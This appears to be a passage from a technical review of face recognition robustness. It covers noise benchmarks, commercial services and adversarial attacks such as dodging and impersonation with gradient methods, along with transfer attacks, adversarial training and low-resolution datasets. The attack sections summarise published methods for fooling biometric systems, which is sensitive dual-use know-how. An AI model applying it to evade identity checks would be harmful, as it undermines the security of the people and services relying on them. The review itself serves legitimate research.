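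They conclude that neural networks suffer more than the older commercial program. In percentage points this is mostly true, but the program started with a lower accept rate. On PaSC it lost 53% of its original accept rate, while LightCNN lost 51% and L-CSSE lost 40%. On MEDS, L-CSSE lost fewer points than the commercial program. Both networks also remained more accurate than the program after the bit flips, so the experiment gives no reason to return to the older method.

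### OODFace: nineteen recognisers at five noise levels

These early networks are now out of date, but OODFace, a benchmark that Kang and colleagues published in 2024, covers newer ones. It applies 20 corruptions, each at five levels, to LFW and two other test sets, one that pairs frontal photographs with side views and one made of video frames. The corruptions include fog, snow, blur, compression and objects in front of the face, as well as the five kinds of noise. Kang and colleagues corrupted all of LFW, so both images in each pair were apparently noisy.

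TopoFR, one of the newest recognisers in the test, scored 99.78% on clean images but averaged 82.18% across the five levels of Gaussian noise. An ArcFace model's score fell from 99.50% to 93.21%. JPEG compression did little harm, lowering the scores of 17 of the 19 models by less than 1.3 points on average.

AdaFace, whose loss adapts the margin to image quality, fell from 99.83% accuracy to an average of 92.92% across the five severity levels, based on the results for each level in the supplement. The average printed in the main results, 87.68%, is wrong because it includes only the mildest and most severe levels. The printed AdaFace averages for the other corruptions that can be checked, such as impulse noise and JPEG compression, contain the same mistake. The table below uses the results for each level.

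| Recogniser | Clean | $\sigma=0.08$ | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 98.93% | 98.42% | 96.47% | 91.02% | 81.22% | 93.21% |
| AdaFace | 99.83% | 99.70% | 99.57% | 98.02% | 91.68% | 75.65% | 92.92% |
| TopoFR | 99.78% | 99.37% | 96.72% | 86.52% | 69.85% | 58.47% | 82.19% |
| ShuffleNet | 99.43% | 97.67% | 93.03% | 80.45% | 60.47% | 52.02% | 76.73% |
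| SphereFace | 98.20% | 92.65% | 83.20% | 71.30% | 62.37% | 56.12% | 73.13% |

At the mildest noise level, eighteen of the nineteen models lost less than two points, and only SphereFace, one of the oldest, lost more. At the most severe level, scores ranged from 52% to 81%, and several models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In their introduction, Kang and colleagues report that after they added "light Gaussian noise" to faces, a leading open-source model, TopoFR, scored 82.2% and Tencent's commercial service found no face in 48.9% of cases. Both figures are averages over five noise levels, including one with a standard deviation of 0.38, more than a third of the distance between black and white. Under noise that could fairly be called light, TopoFR scored 99.37%.

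Kang and colleagues do not state the pixel scale for these standard deviations, but it is very likely 0 to 1. *RobustGait* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people by their walk, uses the same five values and states that it first rescales pixels to that range.

The results can't show that salt-and-pepper noise is inherently the most harmful kind, because its true densities are unknown. If a stray percent sign fully explained the odd settings, the mildest level would have a density of 1%. But for ArcFace, AdaFace, TopoFR and SphereFace, that level did about as much harm as impulse noise at a density of 6% to 8%.

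Any ranking of corruptions depends on the chosen severity levels, because the third level of blur is not matched to the third level of noise. Under defocus blur, 17 of the 19 models each lost more than 10 points on average, and the ArcFace model lost more than it did under Gaussian noise. Kang and colleagues nevertheless write that defocus blur and colour shift caused negligible harm, which is true only of colour shift.

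Heavy noise also reduces contrast, but this reduction by itself explains little of the damage. At $\sigma=0.38$, clipping leaves roughly 70% of the original contrast. The mildest contrast corruption in OODFace leaves only 40%, yet no recogniser lost more than 0.82 points to it.

All the noise in these experiments is synthetic. To check whether their images were realistic, Kang and colleagues compared simulated ageing with photographs of people at different ages, and face recognition systems scored similarly on both. They report no such comparison for noise.

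### What makes one recogniser more robust than another

Kang and colleagues state that robustness to corruption is uncorrelated with accuracy on clean images. For Gaussian noise, this depends on the level, as clean accuracy is a good guide to how a recogniser handles a little noise but a poor guide to how it handles a lot. Across the nineteen models, the correlation between clean and noisy accuracy is 0.91 at $\sigma=0.08$ and 0.31 at $\sigma=0.38$, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. SphereFace is an outlier at the mildest level, but the correlation there is still 0.88 without it. When noisy accuracy is averaged over the five levels, with AdaFace corrected, the correlation is 0.56.

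Accuracy on clean images is an especially poor guide for choosing among the best models, because they are nearly tied on it. TopoFR and AdaFace differ by three correct pairs out of 6,000 on clean LFW images, and by 690 when noise is added at $\sigma=0.18$.

Kang and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that ArcFace did well under noise because of its loss. A second model with the ArcFace loss and almost the same number of parameters averaged 87.05% under Gaussian noise, six points below the first. TopoFR, which also builds on the ArcFace loss, did worse still. The loss may still have some influence, since five models that share one architecture but differ in their loss had averages ranging from 80.40% to 89.23%. Of these five, the model trained with an ordinary classification loss without a margin averaged 81.77%, slightly better than one of the four trained with margin losses.

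Architecture seems to matter about as much. Six models that use the same loss, CosFace, with different architectures average between 75.69% and 84.66%. The best is MobileFace, with 1.2 million parameters. ResNet50 has 40.3 million and scored 84.10%, so a larger network is not necessarily more robust.

AdaFace's adaptive margin is a more plausible explanation for its success. AdaFace scored 92.92%, nearly six points above the ArcFace model with the same architecture. However, Kang and colleagues list each model's architecture and loss but not its training images, and different training images could have the same effect. Correcting the averages increases AdaFace's lead over the better ArcFace model across all 20 corruptions from 0.04 points to about 1.6. Over the five kinds of noise, AdaFace and that ArcFace model are almost level, at 92.8% and 93.1%. AdaFace is ahead at the four milder levels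 of Gaussian noise but clearly behind at the most severe one.

Kang and colleagues also suggest that noise is so harmful because recognisers rely too much on high-frequency phase, which roughly means the exact position of fine detail. They illustrate this with plots of how corruption scatters the embeddings but do not test it. Their pixelation results support part of the idea at most. The most severe pixelation reduces a face to a quarter of its original width in pixels, which destroys most fine detail. TopoFR still scored 95.48% on these images, compared with 58.47% under the most severe Gaussian noise. It evidently needs little real fine detail, though false detail can still ruin its embeddings. Researchers could test the explanation directly by adding fine and coarse noise of equal strength and comparing the damage.

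Among the remedies tested, simple input filters changed average accuracy very little, adversarially trained models did worse than ordinary ones, and restoration networks mainly helped weak recognisers on noisy images.

### Commercial services: most failures came before recognition

Kang and colleagues sent the same corrupted LFW images to the face comparison services of three Chinese companies, Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent. The services had to find the faces themselves and often failed.

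Kang and colleagues therefore report three numbers. The rejection rate is the share of samples for which the service gave no comparison. Accuracy on accepted samples covers only the rest. Overall accuracy counts every rejection as an error, so it equals the accepted share multiplied by the accuracy on accepted samples. For Gaussian noise, averaged over the five levels, the results were:

| Service | Clean accuracy | Rejected | Accuracy on accepted samples | Overall accuracy |
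|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 99.65% | 89.96% | 99.17% | 9.95% |
| iFLYTEK | 97.99% | 71.75% | 91.65% | 25.89% |
| Tencent | 99.75% | 48.87% | 95.94% | 49.05% |

Out of 100 noisy samples, Tencent's service rejected about 49, judged 49 correctly and got 2 wrong. For each of the three services, rejections made up at least 96% of the failures. Improving the recogniser without also improving the detector would have recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

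These figures do not show that the services' recognisers can withstand noise. The rejected samples were probably the noisiest, so the recognisers may not have been tested on the hardest cases. Aliyun's 99.17% covers only the tenth of the samples that it accepted, and most of those may have had only mild noise. Kang and colleagues report the service results only as averages over the five levels, so Tencent's overall rejection rate of 49% could mean that its service accepted nearly all lightly noisy faces and rejected nearly all heavily noisy ones.

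A sample here is most likely a pair of photographs, because accuracy is measured on pairs and the three numbers share one denominator. If both images in a pair are noisy, and a service rejects the pair when it fails to detect either face, then the share of individual photographs in which Tencent's service found no face is between about 24% and 49%. The paper's introduction gives 48.9% as a share of images, which is the upper limit under these assumptions.

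How serious a rejection is depends on the application. A phone can ask its owner to try again, and it correctly stays locked to a stranger whose face it fails to detect. An investigator with only one noisy photograph cannot try again. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these cases, so Aliyun's 9.95% does not mean that the service would do better by guessing.

Rejection rates varied greatly with the type of corruption. Each service rejected fewer than 1% of samples with JPEG compression, but with shot noise they rejected 94%, 85% and 63%, in the order of the table. Aliyun's service rejected every sample with salt-and-pepper noise, so its accuracy on accepted samples is undefined for that condition. Kang and colleagues entered it as zero, which lowered Aliyun's average across all conditions to 94.47%, and named Tencent's service the most accurate on accepted samples, at 96.71%. Without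 that zero, Aliyun's average is about 99.2%. However, Aliyun's service also accepted fewer samples, which favours it in this comparison.

Kang and colleagues also asked four vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that take both images and text, whether two corrupted faces belonged to the same person. The two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-VL-Plus, answered correctly 98.98% and 87.76% of the time. The two open-source models scored 52.04% and 50.00% because they almost always answered that the people were different.

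GPT-4o-mini's result looks far better than that of any specialised recogniser under heavy noise, but the test was probably tiny. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 98, such as 97 out of 98, which suggests 98 pairs spread over 20 types of corruption. With one error in 98 pairs, the true accuracy could easily be as low as 94%. The average also mixes noise with corruptions that hardly affect recognisers. A fair comparison would test the specialised recognisers and the vision-language models on the same noisy pairs.

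### Recent benchmarks in neighbouring fields

In two 2026 benchmarks outside face recognition, models that were nearly equal on clean images also differed widely under noise. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tests recognition of handwritten Tamil characters. Four of its networks scored between 97.7% and 97.9% on clean characters. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, ConvNeXt still scored 97.81% and Swin 97.57%, but EfficientNet fell to 84.69% and RegNet to 68.35%. Two small networks fell even lower, ShuffleNet to 11.16% and MnasNet to 0.66%.

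These numbers come from handwritten characters rather than faces, so they do not confirm the figures in OODFace. They do make it less likely that recognisers differ so widely only on LFW. They are also evidence against the idea that small networks are generally as safe as large ones, despite MobileFace's good result.

*Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) tests networks that classify a driver's eyes as open or closed. Of the corruptions tested, Gaussian noise caused the largest and most uneven losses. DeiT-Tiny's score fell gradually, from 0.97 out of 1 under mild noise to 0.81 under severe noise. Two small networks, MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2, labeled nearly every eye as closed under mild noise, and their scores dropped to 0.46.

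A face recogniser with an accuracy near 50% on LFW can be making mostly one kind of error. Kang and colleagues report accuracy without the rates of false rejection and false acceptance, so ShuffleNet's 52% under the heaviest Gaussian noise could describe a recogniser that locks out its rightful users or one that lets strangers in.

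## Experiments with computed perturbations, and training against them

Under the linear approximation, the attacker's advantage over random noise is a factor of about 194 for a face crop. Experiments on real recognisers also find a large advantage, around a hundredfold, when the attacker has a copy of the network. The advantage is much less reliable when the attacker has to guess which network will process the picture or how the system will crop it.

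### Two goals

An attacker who adds computed noise to a face image may want either of two things. In dodging, they want to avoid a match with their own enrolled photograph. In impersonation, they want a match with somebody else's. Let $s(x+\delta)$ again be the cosine similarity between the altered probe and the enrolled image. With a limit of $\epsilon$ on the change to any one value, the two problems are

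$$\text{dodging: }\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}s(x+\delta)\qquad\qquad\text{impersonation: }\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}s(x+\delta)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any value. Dodging succeeds when the score falls below the system's threshold, and impersonation succeeds when the score reaches it. The attacker only needs a $\delta$ that meets the relevant condition, not one that gives the true minimum or maximum score.

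*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a large benchmark of attacks on face recognition, states both problems in terms of the squared distance between the embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, this equals $2-2s$, so the problems are equivalent to those stated in terms of $s$.

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, using the gradient at the original image. It changes every value by the full $\epsilon$, which is the best choice under the linear approximation.

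Stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. For dodging, one step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\,g(x+\delta_t)\big)$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the current altered image and $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping brings any value that has strayed beyond $\pm\epsilon$ back to the limit. For impersonation, the minus sign becomes a plus. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which often starts from a random point within the budget. A near-identical variant called the basic iterative method starts from the original image. Yang and colleagues used only the second, because the two performed about equally well.

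Across fifteen recognisers, the single-step method needed a perturbation limit 18% to 66% higher than the iterated method for a typical dodging attempt to succeed. So the gradient changes from step to step, but slowly enough that a single step is still useful.

### How small a perturbation is enough

Yang and colleagues tested fifteen recognisers, all trained in the ordinary way, on image pairs from LFW and three other collections. They altered one image of each pair and searched for the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack worked. The table gives the median of these budgets, in grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, for some of the recognisers on LFW under the iterated method.

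| Recogniser | Clean accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| CosFace, larger network | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |

No recogniser had a median above 1.8 grey levels for either goal, so the usual budget of 8 is more than four times what a typical attack on these models requires. Some medians were below one grey level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so an attacker would have to round changes that small before saving the picture.

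Another attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds instead of working within a per-value limit. The median dodging perturbation it found against ArcFace had a root mean square of 0.79 grey levels. The heaviest Gaussian noise that Kang and colleagues applied was over 120 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 97 grey levels, but did less damage. Under that noise, what appears to be the same ArcFace model was still right 81.22% of the time, so it rejected at most 38% of genuine pairs. The comparison is rough because Kang and colleagues added noise to both images in each pair.

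When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, impersonation was easier than dodging for fourteen of the fifteen recognisers Yang and colleagues tested, although they write that it is generally harder. This is probably because they chose the thresholds for accuracy on LFW, which makes the thresholds lenient. ArcFace's, for example, corresponds to a cosine of 0.28. An impostor pair that starts at 0.05 has to rise by only 0.23 to be accepted, while a genuine pair that starts at 0.70 has to fall by 0.42 to be rejected. A bank or border agency would set a stricter threshold, which would make impersonation harder and dodging easier.

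They also conclude that the most accurate recognisers are not substantially more robust. In practice that is right, since all fifteen fail at changes nobody would notice. But clean accuracy does correlate with the median perturbation needed, at about 0.7 for dodging and only about 0.3 for impersonation. Their claim that architecture matters more than the loss holds only for dodging. For impersonation, five losses on one architecture gave medians from 0.92 to 1.41, a wider range than eight architectures trained with one loss.

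### When the attacker can't see the model

All of these figures are for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network and can compute its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but can send the system many trial images and learn from its answers, or compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target. Perturbations can transfer in this way because networks trained for the same task tend to share some weaknesses.

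Yang and colleagues used each of their fifteen models as the substitute for attacks on the others, with a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels. Perturbations transferred well between networks of the same architectural family and between networks trained with similar margin losses. Small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were the easiest targets. Transfer was generally harder than between ordinary object classifiers, and they suggest this is because different recognisers rely on different parts of the face. Covering small patches around the facial landmarks while computing a perturbation kept it from depending on a few places and made it transfer better.

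One of the two commercial services in the study gave the wrong answer in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts that used transferred perturbations. The other was more resistant, but Yang and colleagues still did not consider it reliable.

The choice of substitute can make a large difference. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Visual Quality and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, computed impersonation attacks on a small network, MobileFace, and tried them on three others. Every attack succeeded on MobileFace. Depending on the method, 65.4% to 80.9% also succeeded on IRSE50, but only 4.4% to 8.0% on IR152 and 6.7% to 10.2% on FaceNet. An average over the three targets would not be representative of any of them. An attacker who knows nothing about the target also cannot tell in advance whether the success rate will be high or low.

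### Cropping, compression and re-photographing

Most attack experiments start from aligned face crops, so the perturbation reaches the recogniser exactly as the attacker computed it. In a deployed system, detection, cropping and resizing can each change the perturbation.

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, isolated the effects of face detection and resizing. They gave the attacker the same recogniser as the target system, an ArcFace model, but not always the same face detector or resizing method. They ran three published dodging attacks on 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities, with seven detectors and four ways of shrinking the image.

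The attacks' success depended heavily on the face detector, because each detector draws its box differently, while the resizing method usually made little difference. When attacker and system used the same detector, nearly every attack succeeded. When the attacker used faces cropped by CenterFace and the system used OpenCV, success fell to between 22% and 51%. Among three detectors that draw similar boxes, attacks computed with one succeeded at least 98% of the time with the others.

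Even with the right detector, the added noise shifts the detected box slightly. Croft and colleagues left this effect out of their main results. When they reran the detector on the altered images, the average similarity to the original photograph rose from −0.58 to −0.30 for one attack and from −0.16 to 0.00 for another. Both new values are still far too low for a match.

An attacker can partly compensate for a mismatch by computing a perturbation that works across many possible crops and sizes. Using nine variants per step raised success in one mismatched case from 66% to 90%, but weakened the perturbation against the detector the attacker had originally used.

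There are two reasons to treat the success rates with caution. First, Croft and colleagues counted 80% of attacks in one condition as successful, although the altered photographs had an average similarity of 0.72 to the originals. A threshold that rejects such images would probably also reject many genuine photographs, and they do not report how many. Second, they state noise budgets of 8 and 12 grey levels but report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels, which corresponds to a root mean square change of about 60 grey levels. A budget of 8 would give at least 30 decibels. Either they calculated the ratio incorrectly or the perturbations were far larger than stated and visible to anyone. The finding that crops matter probably still holds, because it compares attacks of the same strength.

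Compression offers less protection than it first appears to. Yang and colleagues applied three simple transformations to images before passing them to an ordinary recogniser, and measured the smallest dodging perturbations again. The table gives the median perturbation sizes as root mean squares in grey levels. The first row most likely shows the same recogniser without a transformation.

| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Iterated gradient attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
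|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 1.36 | 0.75 |
| Fewer grey levels | 99.6% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 2.05 | 1.86 |

JPEG compression appears to increase the perturbation needed to cause an error by about 60% when measured with the iterated attack, but has no effect when measured with the Carlini–Wagner attack. A successful attack proves that a perturbation of that size can cause an error, while a failed attack may have missed one that would. The result from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is the stronger of the two, is therefore more reliable, and it shows that compression did not increase the perturbation needed.

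Random resizing more than doubled the required perturbation and barely reduced accuracy. However, an attacker who expects resizing can average over many random sizes, much as Croft and colleagues averaged over crops, and would then probably need a smaller perturbation than the table shows.

The attack is harder if the attacker has to print the picture or show it on a screen, because the system's camera adds its own blur, grain and lighting, and a pattern only one or two grey levels deep has to survive them. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, list the difficulty of producing such perturbations physically as one of three main limits on this kind of attack. The experiments of Yang, Zhou and Croft and their colleagues all used digital files, so their success rates don't show how well the attacks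 would work with a printed picture in front of a camera.

### Is the threat overstated?

The other two limits that Cao and colleagues name are the computing power needed and the number of trial images. An attacker who learns from a hidden system's answers typically needs between 10,000 and a million of them, and an operator should notice that many failed attempts from one source. They also question whether invisibility matters, because many access gates have no guard who might be suspicious of a strange-looking face. In their survey, people working in the industry rated visible attacks that are cheap and easy to carry out as more dangerous to commercial systems than sophisticated invisible ones. Cao and colleagues have a reason to stress this result, since the same paper proposes a visible attack, but their argument about unguarded gates doesn't depend on the survey.

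Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, are among the researchers who consider adversarial perturbations the most dangerous type of attack on face verification. They cite the rapid growth in papers on the subject, but the number of papers measures researchers' interest rather than harm. They also concede that the white-box setting may not occur in practice, since companies rarely publish their models.

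There are better arguments for concern. Attackers can get a copy of the model when an operator builds on a freely available recogniser. Researchers have also developed a method for getting around each obstacle to transfer, such as averaging over crops. The noise need not make a picture look worse, either. Zhou and colleagues ran the photographs through a face restoration network while adding the perturbation, and three volunteers rated the results higher in quality than the originals. People who alter photographs in this way may also not be criminals. Croft and colleagues present dodging as a privacy tool for people who don't want strangers to look up their online pictures, and such users could come to far outnumber fraudsters.

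Specifying the application resolves much of this disagreement. If a system accepts uploaded files or searches pictures collected from the web, the attacker controls every pixel, and small perturbations are a realistic danger. When the system takes the picture with its own camera, the attacker controls only what is in front of the lens, so a disguise or a printed photograph is the more pressing problem and Cao and colleagues have the stronger case.

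### Training on the worst case

Filters that try to remove a perturbation leave the recogniser as it is. Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself, by showing it attacked images during training. Yang and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\omega,W}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i,\,W\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\eta_i$ within the budget that gives each training image $x_i$ the highest loss $\mathcal L$. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's parameters $\omega$ and the centres $W$ of the training identities to lower that loss. The two steps alternate for every batch of images. The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly, so PGD approximates it.

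In this benchmark, the inner attack had a budget of 8 grey levels and took nine steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training required roughly ten times the usual computation. The computation also grows with the number of identities. A variant called TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against a penalty for changing the output when the image is perturbed.

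With an ordinary classification loss, PGD training raised the median dodging perturbation under the iterated attack from 1.66 to 10.34 grey levels, a factor of 6.2. This is above the budget used in training, so a typical attack with a budget of 8 failed even though the attacker had access to the network. Protection was weaker when perturbation size was measured in other ways. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the root mean square perturbation rose from 0.78 to 2.06, a factor of 2.6. Random resizing alone had reached 1.86.

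Adversarial training also blocks most transferred attacks. Zhou and colleagues' attacks succeeded between 1.6% and 8.4% of the time against adversarially trained versions of their three target networks. The largest drop was for IRSE50, where the success rate of their best attack fell from 80.9% to 8.4%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean photographs. The PGD-trained model scored 91.3% on LFW and the TRADES model 91.0%, compared with 99.6% for the ordinary one. That is about twenty times as many errors, which honest users would face even if no one attacked the system. PGD-trained models that used margin losses scored lower still, from 85.0% to 88.9%. Some of the gap may come from the training images, because the defended models were trained on CASIA-WebFace and the ordinary ones may have had a larger or cleaner set. A fair comparison would require training both on the same photographs.

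Kilany and Mahfouz warn that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to kinds of attack not used in their training. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested this with an attack that generates a new face image instead of adding a small perturbation to an existing one. The targets included adversarially trained models from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, and a model with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. One model was vulnerable, while other adversarially trained models resisted the attack. Training against small perturbations can therefore protect against other kinds of attack, but not reliably.

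### Random noise remains a problem

Kang and colleagues tested seven adversarially trained recognisers on their corrupted LFW images. These networks were trained to withstand the worst perturbation of a given size, but they did not cope easily with random ones. The table compares each one with the ordinary model that uses the same loss. Accuracy under Gaussian noise is the average over five levels.

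| Training | Loss | Clean | Gaussian noise | Points lost | Points lost by ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Softmax | 90.85% | 71.37% | 19.5 | 17.8 |
| PGD | CosFace | 85.53% | 71.01% | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| PGD | AM-Softmax | 84.57% | 70.63% | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| PGD | ArcFace | 87.07% | 73.78% | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| TRADES | Softmax | 90.65% | 79.05% | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| TRADES | CosFace | 90.43% | 79.03% | 11.4 | 11.0 |
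| TRADES | ArcFace | 94.92% | 81.08% | 13.8 | 12.6 |

All seven models were less accurate under noise than their ordinary counterparts, which scored between 81.77% and 89.23%. Their lower accuracy without noise explains part of this, but six of the seven also lost more points than their counterparts when noise was added. The exception is the TRADES model with the softmax loss, which still ended up almost three points below the ordinary model.

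The result is less surprising given that even the mildest Gaussian noise in this benchmark is far larger than any perturbation within a budget of 8 grey levels, so training never covered disturbances that large. Lower clean accuracy probably also means that more genuine pairs are close to the threshold before noise is added, where a small fall in the score is enough to reject them. If this explanation is right, adversarial training should help at the mildest noise level and hurt at the others, but the published averages can't show whether it does.

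Reduced contrast did far more damage than noise. The seven models averaged between 57.8% and 66.5% on low-contrast faces, while the ordinary models with the same losses stayed near 89%. Fog, which also reduces contrast, had a similar effect. The limit of 8 grey levels on the training perturbations may be part of the reason. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore any pattern that a change of that size could create or erase. At the two most severe settings, contrast falls to 10% and 5% of the original, so a pixel 60 levels from the image's average ends up only 6 or 3 levels from it, and the network ignores most of the differences that make up the face. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if the PGD-trained softmax model had performed at chance level at those two settings, it would have averaged only about 69% at the three milder ones, where much more of the contrast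 remains.

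## Low resolution and real poor-quality images

Most of the experiments so far degraded a good photograph in only one way. A surveillance camera can capture a face that is small, blurred, dark and compressed at the same time, and the software may then crop it badly.

### What a small face loses

The average image in TinyFace, a test set of real low-resolution faces, is 20 by 16 pixels. A colour image of that size has 960 values, about 2.6% of the 37,632 in a standard crop. The software enlarges the image before recognition, but ordinary enlargement only interpolates between existing values.

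Face recognition models can stay accurate even when images lose a lot of detail. When Sarıtaş and Ekenel shrank LFW photographs without changing anything else, their ArcFace model lost almost no accuracy at a ratio of 4, which leaves a face 28 pixels wide. Its accuracy fell noticeably only when the ratio reached 8, or 14 pixels. Similarly, TopoFR scored 95.48% on faces that Kang and colleagues had pixelated to a width of about 28 pixels.

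Blur removes fine detail but keeps coarse shapes. The widest blur in Sarıtaş and Ekenel's study, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, had almost no effect by itself. Defocus blur in OODFace lowered most recognisers' scores by more than 10 points, presumably because it was stronger.

Misalignment preserves facial detail but shifts the eyes, nose and mouth away from their fixed positions in the aligned crops used to train the recogniser. If a face 16 pixels wide is enlarged to 112 pixels, a one-pixel error in locating the eyes becomes a seven-pixel error. Detectors also make more of these errors on poor-quality images.

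In *ARoFace*, Saadabadi, Malakshan and colleagues (2024) measured the damage to recognition when they slightly and randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the aligned faces in IJB-C, a mixed-quality collection of 31,300 photographs and 117,500 video frames of 3,531 people. The table gives the genuine accept rate of two recognisers with the same architecture and training images.

| Recogniser | False match rate | Aligned | Misaligned |
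|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1 in 100 | 98.54% | 91.11% |
| ArcFace | 1 in 10,000 | 96.81% | 68.89% |
| ArcFace | 1 in 100,000 | 95.31% | 16.17% |
| AdaFace | 1 in 100 | 98.89% | 88.14% |
| AdaFace | 1 in 10,000 | 97.09% | 19.12% |
| AdaFace | 1 in 100,000 | 95.33% | 2.16% |

Both recognisers worked adequately at a lenient threshold. At the strictest threshold, AdaFace, which was designed for poor images, accepted almost nobody. Misalignment probably lowered the scores of genuine pairs. It may also have given a few impostor pairs very high scores, enough to raise a threshold that allows only one false match in 100,000. Saadabadi and colleagues found that the same alignment errors did little harm when the face images were high-quality, so the harm comes from misalignment and poor quality together.

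### Why combined degradations do more harm

Sarıtaş and Ekenel tested 11,760 combinations of seven noise levels, six JPEG settings, five image sizes, eight kinds of blur and seven exposures, with "none" counted as one of the settings in each category. They ran each combination first with both images of every pair degraded and then with only one, and repeated the runs that included noise five times. They published the results as graphs, which are described in words in the table.

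| Degradation | Accuracy when applied alone | Accuracy in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Slight loss at the brightest setting only | Falls about equally for dark and bright images |
| Blur | Almost unchanged | Falls clearly, more so for wider blur |
| Downscaling | Falls only at a ratio of 8 | Falls steadily with size |
| Gaussian noise | Falls only at $\sigma=64$ | Falls once $\sigma$ exceeds 16 |
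| JPEG | Falls sharply below quality 8 | Falls steadily with quality |

Each result in the last column is an average over the settings of the other four degradations, excluding combinations with more than one extreme setting. This average is bound to be lower than the result for one degradation alone because it includes the damage from the other four. The slope is better evidence, since blur alone has almost no effect but accuracy falls as blur widens when other degradations are present. The real slope at the extremes may be even steeper, because the average for an extreme setting includes only milder settings of the other degradations.

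Degradations could cause errors together that none causes alone, even if they don't interact, because accuracy depends only on whether a score crosses the threshold. Suppose a genuine pair scores 0.70 against a threshold of 0.35, and blur, noise and compression each lower the score by 0.15. Any one of them leaves the score at 0.55 and accuracy unchanged. All three lower it to 0.25, and the system rejects the pair. Measuring accuracy under single degradations therefore doesn't show how much closer each one brings the score to the threshold.

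Some degradations make others worse. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A full-sized crop has 196 of these blocks, but a face 14 pixels wide has only four, so coarse compression removes a far larger share of the remaining detail. Blur and downscaling partly destroy the same detail, so their combined effect should be less than the sum of their separate effects.

In the combined runs, accuracy was higher when one image of each pair stayed clean. This matters because a border gate compares a live image with a good enrolled one, while an investigator linking two pieces of surveillance footage has only two poor images to compare.

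### Images that were poor when captured

Four collections of images that no researcher degraded on purpose supply most of the evidence:

- SCface holds surveillance-camera pictures taken at 1.0, 2.6 and 4.2 metres, which the recogniser has to match to good enrolled photographs.
- TinyFace holds 169,403 images, and both probe and gallery are poor. All but about 16,000 are faces of unknown people, which testers add to the gallery as distractors.
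- SurvFace also compares poor images with poor images, and 141,736 of its probes show people who are not in the gallery.
- IJB-S has 350 surveillance videos, 30 hours in all, of 202 people, with seven good photographs of each.

*Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (Chai, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reported strong results on SCface. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver and Riggan, 2026) reported one of the highest TinyFace scores so far. The 2025 and 2026 methods described below were not tested on SCface or IJB-S, so the figures for those two datasets are older.

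| Test | Gallery | Right person ranked first | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCface, 1.0 m | Good photographs | 99.8% | Chai and colleagues, 2023 |
| SCface, 4.2 m | Good photographs | 97.1% | Chai and colleagues, 2023 |
| TinyFace | Poor images | 76.0% | Dilaver and Riggan, 2026 |
| IJB-S | Good photographs from several angles | 71.7% | Saadabadi and colleagues, 2024 |
| IJB-S | Surveillance video | 40.5% | Saadabadi and colleagues, 2024 |

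The SCface results may overstate how well the recogniser performs, because Chai and colleagues first fine-tuned it on pictures of other people from the same collection, presumably taken with the same cameras. Two earlier methods without such fine-tuning reached 88.3% and 85.7% at 4.2 metres.

The two IJB-S rows come from different recognisers. The one that scored 71.7% against good photographs scored only 33.0% when the gallery also came from surveillance video, so it lost more than half of its correct searches because of the poor gallery.

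Ranking the right person first is also the easier part of the task, because a real system must return no match when the person is not enrolled. On SurvFace, Chai and colleagues set the threshold so that 30% of searches for people who were not enrolled returned a false match. Even then, their recogniser put the right person among the top 20 candidates in only 33.2% of searches for enrolled people. When the threshold allowed false matches in only 10% of searches for people who were not enrolled, the figure fell to 22.8%.

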